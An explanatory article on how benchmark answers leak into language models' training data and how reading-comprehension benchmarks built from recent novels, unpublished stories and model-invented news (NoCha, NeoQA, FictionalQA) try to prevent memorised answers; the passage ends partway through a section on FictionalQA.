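# Using New or Invented Texts to Keep Question-Answering Benchmarks Free of Memorised Answers

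## How answers leak into training data and why new text helps

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare language models (the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT). Many are reading tests, in which the model receives a story, an article or a whole book and answers questions about it. Its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The score is meant to measure how well the model reads and reasons, but a model that saw the same story during training may answer from memory, and a correct answer doesn't show whether it did. Benchmark designers have therefore turned to new text, such as recent novels, unpublished stories, news about invented events, and familiar facts with the names changed.

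### Pretraining, cutoffs and the reading test

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Its developer collects a very large amount of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. Once the model has trained on enough sentences about France, it predicts "Paris" after "the capital of France is". Knowledge stored in the parameters this way is called parametric knowledge, as opposed to information the model reads in the prompt. A second stage, post-training, then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant.

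Developers describe their training data only in outline, so an outsider cannot look up whether it includes a particular novel. For example, Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was trained on sources including public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

Outsiders can usually find a model's training cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026, while Anthropic gives June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2. A novel published in mid-May 2026 should therefore be absent from GPT-6 Astra's training data but may be in Claude Fable 5.2's.

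These dates are approximate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive, separately from the training data cutoff, although both are June 2026 for that model. Other developers' dates may cover only the pretraining data, in which case post-training can add slightly newer information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of this and adds that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. Knowledge can also end earlier than stated. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia, often stopped at a very different date from the advertised one, partly because a web crawl from a given month contains many older copies of pages.

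Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't help either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from questions about dated events. Claude Sonnet 4 placed its own cutoff in April 2024, but Anthropic gave January 2025, and the test found breaks in the model's knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. The release date is a firm bound, because a model whose parameters no longer change cannot have learned from text written later. For Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, that leaves about two months of publications before the release in doubt.

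In a reading test, the tester puts the source text (the story, book or article that the questions are about) into the prompt, adds a question and perhaps some answer options, and compares the reply with an answer key. Almost any single novel now fits in a prompt, since Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens, or about 555,000 words by Anthropic's estimate. But even with the text in the prompt, the model can still answer from information stored in its parameters during training, and a correct reply doesn't show whether it did.

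### Three routes into the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data contains the benchmark's source texts, its questions, or other writing that reveals the answers. Some definitions are narrower. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts benchmark items and their close variants as contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "contamination" only for the benchmark itself and places its source texts under the broader term "leakage". The broad definition is more useful for reading tests because a model can learn an answer from the source texts, the questions, or other writing about them.

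The source text is the most obvious thing to leak. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports how likely 14 open-weight models were to continue passages from 200 books word for word. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books and all of a few, while other books yielded little beyond the copyright notice. Popularity explains some of this variation. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) extracted more text from popular books, which probably occur many times in the training data. They rebuilt nearly all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with models of the same family.

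Questions and answers leak by a different path, usually through copies. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) traced contaminated items to web pages the benchmark was built from, online quizzes that borrowed from it, and blogs and papers that quoted an item as an example. *Gaperon* (2025) identifies an educational website that carried much of the electrical engineering portion of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, with answers and explanations. Benchmark designers add to the problem when they reuse existing material. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

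*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports evidence of this route from a test of four base models (models fresh from pretraining). Each model received some solved examples and one question, and the researchers let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other items from the same benchmark, none of which were in the prompt. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with options and correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of it. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6 to 14.2. This correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have answered some of those questions without having memorised them.

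The models reproduced a smaller share of the reading tests in that experiment. On DROP, whose questions concern Wikipedia passages, the four models wrote out between 1.9% and 3.3% of the items. These figures may understate the leak, because the method catches only what a model recites.

Secondary writing is the hardest source of leaked answers to remove. Suppose a benchmark asks which teacher in *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* is secretly serving Voldemort. A developer can delete both the novel and the file containing this question from the training data, but the answer, Professor Quirrell, remains in plot summaries, film reviews, study guides, fan wikis and forum arguments. Few of these share enough wording with the question or the book for a filter to catch them. Synthetic data may also contain the answer if the model that generated it had learned the story.

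In a study of how to make models forget, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating this route. It started from a model whose pretraining data did not include the Harry Potter books. One copy was then trained on the books and on articles from a fan wiki, and a second copy on the wiki articles alone. Given the opening of a passage from the books, the first copy continued it almost perfectly, scoring 99.8 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap, while the wiki-only copy scored 14.3. The gap was much narrower on questions about the books, asked without the books in the prompt. The first copy scored 59.4 and the wiki-only copy scored 28.9, about half as much.

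That half probably overstates how much the model learned from the wiki. Overlap scoring gives credit for guessable words, and in a parallel test on BBC news, a model that had not trained on the relevant articles still scored 33.1. But the questions included minor details that a wiki is unlikely to record, such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son at breakfast. Answers to questions about the main plot would likely leak more.

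Some contamination checks now account for web pages from which a reader could work out an answer. The checker in *BenchMarker* (2026) labels these separately from questions that appear online with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes web searches for 513 MMLU questions. It counts 13.8% as contaminated under a strict rule that required both substantial overlap with the question's wording and the exact text of the answer. The answer alone turned up for 25.3%. Some of those hits must be coincidence, since a short answer can occur on an unrelated page, but a filter that looks only for copied questions would miss the rest.

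### Verbatim and factual memorisation

The Harry Potter experiment measured two kinds of memory. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce the exact wording of a training text. Researchers usually test for it by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest. Factual memorisation is the ability to state what a training text said without reproducing its wording. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) draws the distinction in these terms and tests for factual memorisation by asking questions about documents the model has trained on.

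For question answering, factual memorisation is a bigger worry than verbatim memorisation. A question seldom uses the book's own sentences, and its answer is often a name, a date or a choice between options. A model can answer "Quirrell" without being able to recite a line of the novel. So even a thorough attempt to extract a book's text, if it fails, is weak evidence that a benchmark about the book is safe. Secondary writing makes this worse, because a model can learn the plot from a study guide that contains hardly any of the book's prose.

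### From children's stories to web-scale training

Researchers were using invented text to test machines before answers leaking into training data became a problem. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), in *MCTest*, published 500 short stories with 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether a machine could understand a text. They were concerned that a system might skip the text and look the answer up in a repository such as Wikipedia, so they used fiction, where the answer would normally be found only in the story.

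For the MCTest benchmark, hired online workers wrote stories of 150 to 300 words for young children, with four questions each. A program rejected any word outside a list of about 8,000 that a seven-year-old would probably know. This kept the need for world knowledge low. In one sample story, James the Turtle goes to the grocery store and pulls something off the shelves, and the question asks whether it was pudding, fries, food or splinters. The answer is pudding, and an encyclopedia would not help a reader find it.

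Richardson and colleagues also saw that a system could answer questions about a fictional story without understanding it. If only one of the four options appeared in the story, the system could simply pick that one, so they asked for wrong options that used words from the story. They also required at least two questions per story to draw on more than one sentence. Even so, a simple program that matched words in the question and options against words in the story got about 58% right, compared with 25% for guessing and an average of about 97% for human raters. Word matching of this kind is a shortcut, which is a way to reach a correct answer without understanding or remembering the source text.

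In 2013, Richardson and colleagues planned to add stories from time to time so that researchers would not tune their methods to the existing ones. Memorised tests became a threat later, when models were trained on web-scale text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, devoted a section to the problem. The training data included a large part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI's researchers tried to remove everything that overlapped with their benchmarks, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They reported no result for the Children's Book Test, a benchmark made from old children's fiction, because almost all of it was in the training data.

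Their check flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests, including DROP. In every case the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. They considered this harmless because the model gained "only background information" and could not memorise the answer to a specific question. That reasoning rules out verbatim memorisation of the question file but not memorisation of facts, because the background information in a reading test contains the answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that training a model on documents alone raises its accuracy on questions about them, although some of the gain may come from familiarity with the documents' style.

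### Recent text and invented text

Benchmark designers who speak of "new" text usually want text that is both recent and invented. A text is recent for a given model if it appeared after that model's training cutoff, and invented if its people and events are not real. A text can have either property without the other, and each rules out a different way that a model could already know the answers.

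Using text newer than a model's training cutoff closes all three routes if the cutoff is accurate, because the text, the questions and the commentary did not yet exist. The model can still predict an answer from older facts. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *FinCutBench*, for which they wrote 9,000 finance questions, sorted by month, to find where a model's knowledge ends. Each question had to be recent and have an answer that was hard to infer from earlier information, such as the interest rate a central bank announces at a meeting. A question about who chaired the same meeting would be equally recent, but a model could often answer it from last year's news.

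Using an invented story, as MCTest did, prevents a model from answering questions from knowledge of the real world, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning the story itself in training. *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* is entirely made up, yet readers have quoted, summarised and explained it for more than 150 years. The MCTest stories have the same problem. Microsoft put them online for free download, with the answers, so a developer who collects web text today may well collect them too.

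| Source text | What its date or invention excludes | What a model may still bring to it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and factual (a long-standing Wikipedia article) | Nothing | The text, the questions and the facts |
| Old and invented (*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*) | Real-world knowledge | The text, the plot and the commentary |
| Recent and factual (a news report from last month) | The text and writing about it | Older facts that make the answer predictable |
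| Recent and invented (a story written after the model's release) | The text, writing about it and most real-world knowledge | Familiar plots and familiar types of question |

Benchmarks that aim for both properties, such as NoCha with its questions about recently published novels, belong in the last row. Even there, a high score has more than one possible explanation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The next problem is new to both, but the second model may solve it by something like muscle memory. They argue that a right answer alone does not show whether the model memorised, recognised a pattern or reasoned. Some of these possibilities can be tested. A closed-book test, for example, asks the questions without the source text to measure how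 many a model can answer without reading it. The question for every kind of new text is therefore which explanations of a high score the designer has ruled out and which remain.

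## Questions about recently published or unpublished fiction

New novels are a convenient source of text that is both recent and invented. Publishers bring out thousands a year, each with a publication date that a tester can compare with a model's training cutoff. However, someone has to read a novel before writing questions about it, and Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) estimate in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that reading an average book takes at least 8 to 10 hours. For their benchmark, NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), they mostly avoided paying for this reading time by recruiting people who had already read recent novels.

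### How readers built NoCha

The researchers asked 18 freelancers and 5 volunteers which books from 2023 and 2024 they had read, and bought those books. The collection has 67 titles. Four are classics (*The Great Gatsby*, *Anne of Green Gables*, *Little Women* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*), which the researchers added because they could publish questions about them freely. The other 63 are recent, and all are fiction except one book of humorous essays. The books average about 98,500 words, and the longest has 257,000.

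The idea of starting from books people had already read came from FABLES, a dataset that Kim and colleagues made earlier in 2024 to check whether models summarise novels accurately. NoCha replaces the summaries with short claims, which readers wrote in minimal pairs. Each pair has one true and one false claim about the same event that differ in a single detail. In an example on the NoCha website, from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The "key" is actually a cure for a poison.

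To rule out easy questions, the instructions required readers to include some truth in each false claim and to do more than swap one character's name for another's. If the book belonged to a series, a person should be able to judge the claim only after reading that particular volume. In about 30% of pairs, a model wrote one claim and a reader then wrote the other. The researchers wanted more than the roughly 15 pairs per book they got, but good pairs became much harder to write after the first 10 to 15.

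To measure human accuracy, Karpinska and colleagues hired other people who had read six of the books to judge 152 claims. Their answers matched the original labels on 148, or 97.4%. This figure is for single claims, whereas the models were scored on pairs. The paper gives two different numbers, two and four, for how many of the 76 pairs contained a disagreement, so the human score on pairs is between 95% and 97%. One disagreement arose because the person who wrote a claim about *The Great Gatsby* had confused the book with a film of it, which shows that people can also rely on something other than the source text.

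The 1,001 pairs and the checks on them cost $3,330 and took two researchers about 160 hours each. That is cheap for the amount of reading involved, but it produced only about 15 pairs per book. *Too Long, Didn't Model*, which introduces another benchmark made from novels, attributes the small size of such benchmarks to the cost of annotating long texts by hand.

### Scoring by the pair

Each prompt gives the model the entire book and one claim. The model must explain its reasoning in at most one paragraph and then answer true or false. The two claims in a pair go into separate prompts, so the model can't compare them. It gets credit only if it judges both correctly, and its pair accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right.

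Suppose a test has four pairs, each with one true and one false claim. A model that always answers "true" judges four of the eight claims correctly, or 50%, but it gets no pair right and scores 0%. A model that guesses at random also judges half the claims correctly on average. Its chance of getting both claims in a pair right is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so its expected score is 25%.

The difference is large. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, correctly labelled 77.5% of the true claims it judged and 75.9% of the false ones. It would have scored about 77% on an ordinary true-or-false test, but its pair accuracy was 55.8%. If its two verdicts on each pair had been independent, the expected pair accuracy would have been 0.775 × 0.759, or 58.8%. So getting one claim in a pair right did not make GPT-4o more likely to get the other right. That is odd if its correct answers came from finding the relevant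 part of the book, because the same part is usually enough to judge both claims.

The pair about Nusis shows how this can happen. One model rejected the true claim because it wrongly held that nobody found the key in a certain wooden chest. The false claim places the key in the same chest, but the model did not object to that detail there. Scoring each claim separately would have counted the second answer as correct.

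Pair accuracy therefore guards against guessing and a bias towards answering "true" or "false". It doesn't stop a model from answering from memory of the plot, so NoCha relies on new books to prevent that.

### What the models scored

Karpinska and colleagues tested 11 models in 2024. The table gives pair accuracy for the six commercial ones, with separate figures for different groups of books.

| Model | All pairs | Without the classics | Books from 2023 | Books from 2024 |
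|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 55.3% | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 48.1% | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 34.5% | 37.4% | 30.7% |

The models did not all judge the same pairs. The longer books did not fit into the OpenAI models' prompts, and the Gemini models refused to process about half the claims, probably because of copyright. On the 354 pairs that all six judged, GPT-4o still came first, with 58.2%.

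The five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) scored between 3.9% and 22.5%, all below the 25% expected from random guessing. A score below chance usually means that a model mostly gave the same answer or failed to answer. With a simplified prompt, for example, Gemma-10M labelled 77.5% of true claims correctly but only 18.7% of false ones, because it mostly answered "true".

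These results are now out of date. The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. In February 2025, Pham, Chang and Iyyer reported in *CLIPPER* that OpenAI's o1-preview led the benchmark with 67.4%. They also raised the scores of small open-weight models above chance, to about 32%, by training them on thousands of claims about older books. The o1-preview score is nearly two years old, so today's models may score higher.

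The models sometimes gave wrong explanations for correct labels. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for seven books they had read. Among correctly labelled claims, the explanation was wrong 16.9% of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For example, GPT-4o rightly rejected a claim about the thriller *Safe and Sound*, but partly justified this with a sentence that is not in the book.

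Much of NoCha's difficulty came from the length of the books, so its low scores don't reflect only the absence of memorised answers. The commercial models got 59.8% of pairs right on claims that a sentence or two of the book could settle, but 41.6% when the evidence was spread through the whole book. In a test that used collections of short stories to vary the length while keeping the claims the same, Claude 3 Opus got 37.7% of pairs right when it received the whole collection and 63.8% when it received only the relevant story. The stories were equally new in both cases. A lower score on NoCha than on a test about old novels is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model had memorised the old novels.

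### How new the books were to the models

Many of NoCha's 63 recent books were already out by the training cutoffs of models it tested. OpenAI gave October 2023 as GPT-4o's cutoff, and 27 of the books had appeared by the end of that month. Anthropic gave August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus, by which time 21 had appeared, and April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by which time all but six had.

By the firmer standard of release dates, very little of NoCha was certainly unseen. Of the 63 recent books, 17 came out after the date on the version of Claude 3 Opus that Karpinska and colleagues tested, two after GPT-4o's, and none after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The researchers considered the 2023 books possible training data and the 2024 books unlikely. Their strongest claim was that the books from May and June 2024 were probably absent.

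Leaving out the classics lowers GPT-4o's score by only half a point, but this is weak evidence that memory gave the model little help. *The Great Gatsby* was the only classic short enough for GPT-4o to process, and it accounts for just 15 of the 617 pairs the model judged, so removing it could hardly have changed the score.

The scores on the classics are more informative, but they differ between models. GPT-4o got 11 of the 15 *Gatsby* pairs right and GPT-4 Turbo got 10, well above their usual rates. The Claude models could fit three of the classics into their prompts. Claude 3 Opus got 24 of 48 pairs right on these, no better than on new books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 11 of 48, or 22.9%, which is below chance, even though the books were almost certainly in its training data.

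Pham and colleagues collected a larger sample of old fiction, 479 out-of-copyright books including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and tested models on minimal pairs about some of them. Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B got 27.9% of these pairs right, little better than guessing. The researchers also report that possible exposure to the books in training did not affect the performance of untuned models. Evidently, having seen a famous novel in training isn't enough for a small model to judge detailed claims about it. It might be enough for a bigger model, since Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of several books word for word.

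The last two columns of the table compare books from 2023 with books from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on the newer books, while the other four models did slightly or clearly better. Each group has only a few hundred pairs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that they may reflect how hard the claims happened to be. Calendar year is also a poor way to divide the books, because most of these models had training cutoffs partway through 2023 or 2024.

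These comparisons give little sign that memory inflated the 2024 scores, but that may be because the claims were too detailed for those models to have memorised, rather than because the books were new. Later models would have to be tested again on later books, because all of NoCha's original books predate the cutoffs of current models.

Karpinska and colleagues regard newly written text, such as novels published after a model's training cutoff, as the safest test, but say it requires constant updates. Each update costs money, which gives designers a reason to have a model write the claims. Pham and colleagues put the cost of a model-written claim at about 5 cents, compared with $1.70 for one written by a human reader.

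The quality of generated claims depends heavily on the method. Only 26.9% of the claims Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a whole book were free of errors, compared with 83.3% when models first condensed the book into chapter outlines and wrote claims from those.

But claims written from outlines seem to be easier. After training on such claims, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0% on new ones of the same kind but only 32.2% on NoCha. Pham and colleagues think this is because NoCha's readers wrote claims about details that an outline leaves out. The two tests' books also differ in age, so we can't tell from these scores how much each difference matters.

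### Realistic and fantastic settings

Even a book that no model has seen may describe a familiar world. Karpinska and colleagues sorted 65 of the 67 books into three groups and combined the results of the six commercial models. Pair accuracy was 56.4% for historical fiction, which they defined as realistic stories set before the Second World War. It was 46.8% for contemporary fiction, meaning realistic stories set after the war, and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy, science fiction and ghost stories.

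They suggest this is because models can rely on parametric knowledge when a story is realistic. A model has learned from other texts how a murder inquiry or a university term works. But the rules of an invented kind of magic are only in the book, so the model has to learn them there and apply them many chapters later. If this is right, a new novel with a realistic setting partly tests what the model already knew.

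The researchers name other possible causes. Difficult claims may be easier to write for some kinds of book than for others, and speculative novels are longer, averaging 148,000 tokens against 115,000 for contemporary ones. Length alone can't explain the differences in scores, because the historical books average 133,000 tokens and had the highest scores.

The historical group is also small, with 37 pairs for the OpenAI models and 52 for the others, and by the paper's definition it should include classics such as *The Great Gatsby*. Higher accuracy on this group might therefore come from memory of those particular books. That doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o's result. Without the *Gatsby* pairs, it would still have 15 of 22 right, or 68%, compared with 59.0% on contemporary fiction and 44.2% on speculative fiction. But 22 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The gap between contemporary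 and speculative fiction is better evidence because it draws on hundreds of pairs and appears in all six models.

### Unpublished stories, web serials and older novels

Benchmark designers can guard against memorisation more reliably with unpublished stories than with recently published ones. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang, Chilton and McKeown, 2024) tested how well models summarise short stories that had never been shared online. The writers supplied the stories and judged the summaries. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B each made factual mistakes in more than half of their summaries.

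With unpublished fiction, the guarantee that a model has not seen the text depends on the writer's word rather than on a training cutoff, so it holds even if the model's developer gives no cutoff date. Unpublished work also has no reviews or plot summaries. But it is harder to find than a recent novel, which any keen reader can suggest, because few writers have finished work that they have shown to no one and are willing to hand over.

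Fiction.liveBench takes its source texts from Fiction.live, a website where amateur writers post and discuss stories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark as 36 questions about 30 stories. To answer them, a model must track what each character knows and the order of events, and infer what the text only implies.

By 2025 the top scores on the benchmark were close to the maximum. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* reported that o3 was the first model to score 100% on stories of 128,000 tokens, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 90.6%. The best score on NoCha a few months earlier was much lower, at 67.4%, although the models and the kinds of question were different.

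These stories are less clearly excluded from training data than unpublished work is. They are on a public website along with their readers' comments, so a web crawler can collect both. A story stays out of the training data only if it is newer than the model's cutoff or the crawler missed it. A serial can also begin before the cutoff and end after it, so that only the opening chapters are in the training data. A model could then answer questions about the characters and the situation from memory, but would still need the text to answer questions about the ending. A little-known serial does carry slightly less risk than a famous novel, because it has fewer study guides and reviews.

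NovelQA, a set of questions about full-length novels, offers the weakest protection of the four. It relies largely on older, widely available books, which gives its designers a wide choice. Karpinska and colleagues object that such novels are probably in models' training data, along with the many articles and summaries about them. NovelQA's choice of books does not prevent this, so its designers check for memorised answers separately, with a closed-book test. InfiniteBench, a similar benchmark, changes the characters' names instead, but GPT-4 Turbo still recognised the original novels.

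Their other objection is to the type of question. NovelQA classifies 35% of its questions as needing several pieces of evidence, but some of these only require counting. One asks how many times a character called Bran jumped off something and ran. Such questions are still useful, because study guides are unlikely to record the answers, so a model that knows the plot from secondary writing would have to look through the book.

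### What a recent date cannot exclude

A newly published book may contain previously published text. NoCha lists Kelly Link's story collection *White Cat, Black Dog* under March 2023, but one of the pairs for that book is about "The Lady and the Fox", which first appeared in an anthology in 2014. Designers who use collections need to check when each story was first published, not just when the collection came out.

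Sequels cause a milder form of the same problem. Colm Tóibín's *Long Island*, another NoCha book, came out in May 2024, but its main character, Eilis Lacey, first appeared in his 2009 novel *Brooklyn*, which was made into a film. A model that learned the plot of *Brooklyn* in training can identify Eilis and her husband without reading *Long Island*. NoCha's rule about series should exclude claims that an earlier volume could settle, but a model could still use what it learned about the characters to follow the new book more easily or to guess what they would do.

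A novel's text can also circulate before its publication date. Some of NoCha's readers wrote their claims from advance copies before the books were on sale. Publishers also send advance copies to reviewers, and often post an opening chapter or a plot description online months ahead. A novel published a few weeks after a model's cutoff may therefore have left traces in the training data. These traces mostly concern the beginning of the story, because reviewers try not to reveal the ending, so questions about the last third of a book are safer than questions about its premise. It is also safer to use books published several months after the cutoff rather than a few days after.

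Even if a novel is new and nothing about it has leaked, a model may be able to guess parts of the plot from genre conventions. Many of NoCha's novels are romances, and in a romance the two leads nearly always end up together. Suppose the true claim in a pair is that the couple reconciles in the final chapter, and the false claim is that they part for good. A model that has never seen the book can label both correctly by following the convention, and it would get full credit under pair accuracy. Scoring by pair prevents a model from getting credit by giving the same answer to every claim, but not by picking the more plausible claim in each pair. NoCha's instructions make such pairs less likely because they ask for false claims that are hard to spot. A designer can run a closed-book test to find any that remain.

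## Questions about invented people and events

Benchmark designers can have a language model invent people and events, write documents about them, and then write questions about the documents. This way, they don't have to wait for people to write, publish and read new novels. Because the model invents the facts before it writes the documents, the designers also know each answer and which documents contain it.

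Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the NeoQA benchmark after finding that GPT-4 Turbo could answer many older news questions from memory. NeoQA consists of news articles about fictional events and multiple-choice questions about them, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### How GPT-4o wrote NeoQA's timelines

NeoQA has 15 timelines, each a series of ten events in its own invented setting. Each timeline starts from a one-sentence summary that names nobody. GPT-4o wrote many of these summaries across 20 news genres, and the researchers picked 15 at random. One is about a pop-up restaurant that serves fusion desserts.

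GPT-4o expands the summary into a ten-sentence outline, adds at most two sentences of detail to each sentence, and checks the result against all earlier events in the timeline. After each event, it also updates a file on every invented person, place and organisation. In the dessert timeline, the restaurant becomes Amber Glaze Delights, in the city of Alveris, and a food blogger called Selvia Renek accuses it of unethical sourcing.

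A program looks up each new name on Wikipedia. If it finds a match, GPT-4o generates other names until the search finds no match. This keeps well-known people and companies out of the stories, although the name of a real person without a Wikipedia article could still appear.

GPT-4o could still retell a real event under new names. It writes what its training data makes likely, so after an accusation of unethical sourcing, it will tend to write what usually happened next in real food scandals. Another model that has learned about the same scandals could then answer questions about the story without reading it.

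Glockner and colleagues therefore leave part of the plot to chance. After each event, GPT-4o proposes varied summaries for the next one, and the program picks one at random. GPT-4o then writes three mutually exclusive versions of that summary, and the program picks one of these at random too. For example, if the summary is that a city council votes on a certification scheme, the council might approve the scheme, reject it or postpone the vote. A ten-event timeline has nine such steps, so the choice among three versions alone allows 3⁹ = 19,683 different paths.

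Random choices make the plot harder to predict, but GPT-4o still fills in all the details and can drift back towards a familiar story. In one summary that the program did not choose, Amber Glaze Delights suspends its operations for an internal audit. Renek still publishes an opinion piece about the findings of an audit later in the timeline.

### Articles, questions and the answer key

GPT-4o then writes about each event in the styles of four news outlets: progressive, conservative, objective and sensational. It writes three articles per outlet for each event, 1,800 in total, and each article covers a different selection of sentences from the outline. Because the researchers know which facts went into which article, they can give a model all the facts needed to answer a question, or withhold exactly one of them.

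Two types of question have answers. Time-span questions ask how long passed between two points in the story. Multi-hop questions require the reader to combine two facts about the same person or thing. One multi-hop question asks what the writer of an investigative piece linked to the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about an ethical certification programme. The reader has to learn from one article that Renek wrote the piece, and from another that she questioned whether the programme would be robust enough.

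GPT-4o also altered the multi-hop questions to make them unanswerable. A false-premise question contradicts the story, for example by asking what Renek questioned about the programme's cost. An uncertain-specificity question adds a detail that the story does not establish, such as the programme's ability to address exploitative labour practices. Every question has seven options: the original answer, five wrong answers and "unanswerable".

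The researchers discarded 1,122 (42.5%) of the 2,639 answerable questions in the first draft. They gave GPT-4o only the outline sentences behind each question and removed the 926 questions it could not answer correctly from these. In most of these cases, GPT-4o's answer was that the sentences didn't contain enough information. They also removed 196 time-span questions that gave away too much, for example by stating the dates the reader was supposed to find. The filtered benchmark has 839 multi-hop and 678 time-span questions, plus 5,831 unanswerable ones.

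Three human annotators then checked each of 350 items. The majority agreed with the answer key 94% of the time. Agreement was 100% for multi-hop questions but 87% for uncertain-specificity questions, even though the annotators had an easier task than the models. For the unanswerable questions, they read two relevant sentences instead of whole articles and chose between two options. Some of the models' mistakes on these questions may therefore be due to errors in the key.

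### Complete, missing and misleading evidence

In the main experiment, the models received all the articles published up to the date of the question. When the evidence was complete, they received 83 articles on average, of which about eight were relevant. To create cases with missing evidence, the researchers removed every article that contained one of the necessary facts. The table shows how often models chose the correct option, which is "unanswerable" in the last four columns. Random guessing would score 14.3% in every column.

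| Model | Multi-hop, complete | Time-span, complete | Multi-hop, fact missing | Time-span, fact missing | False premise | Uncertain specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 79.8% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 27.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Phi-3 medium | 79.7% | 53.8% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.5% | 42.9% | 26.7% | 23.1% | 16.2% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.4% | 67.3% | 41.7% | 62.1% | 38.6% | 26.7% |
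| GPT-4 Turbo (499 items) | 88% | 84% | 25.3% | 58% | 15% | 15% |

Phi-3 mini did about as well as Qwen2.5 32B on NeoQA's answerable multi-hop questions, but it almost never selected "unanswerable" when a multi-hop question had no answer. The overall score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model that always or never selects "unanswerable" scores zero. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest overall score, 53.2, compared with 42.4 for GPT-4 Turbo and 12.9 for Phi-3 mini. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

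The type of missing fact also mattered. Suppose the articles linking Renek to #SourcingScandal are gone, but those about her doubts remain. A careful reader can no longer tell whose doubts the question is about. When the models failed on such items, 70% to 91% of their errors, depending on the model, were the answer that would have been right with complete evidence. The models apparently matched "questioned the certification programme" to the most similar sentence without checking who the person was. An ordinary reading test would have counted answers reached by this shortcut as correct.

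### FictionalQA's documents and questions

FictionalQA uses a similar process, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed it to study how models learn facts from training text. This requires documents about facts that no model has already learned.

GPT-4o wrote 100 seed events, each a short paragraph. The prompts included a year and some random words to make the events differ, and an instruction to avoid science-fiction themes such as time travel. GPT-4o then expanded each seed event into a fact sheet listing people, places, dates, events and reasons. From each fact sheet it wrote 15 documents in five styles: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. Finally, it wrote five questions about each document, or 7,500 in total. The answer to one question is Lila Sorvino, the name of the entrepreneur behind some AI-driven ice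 cream carts.

GPT-4o then answered each question twice, once without the document and once with it. A correct answer without the document means that the question is guessable or overlaps with real-world knowledge. A wrong answer with the document suggests that the question or its answer key is faulty. For their experiments, Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-4o got wrong without the document, regardless of how it did with the document. After they removed exact duplicates, 3,036 questions remained.

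### What models learned from the documents

The researchers continued pretraining base models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. They left the questions out of the training data. They then tested the models on the questions, with four answer options each and without the documents.

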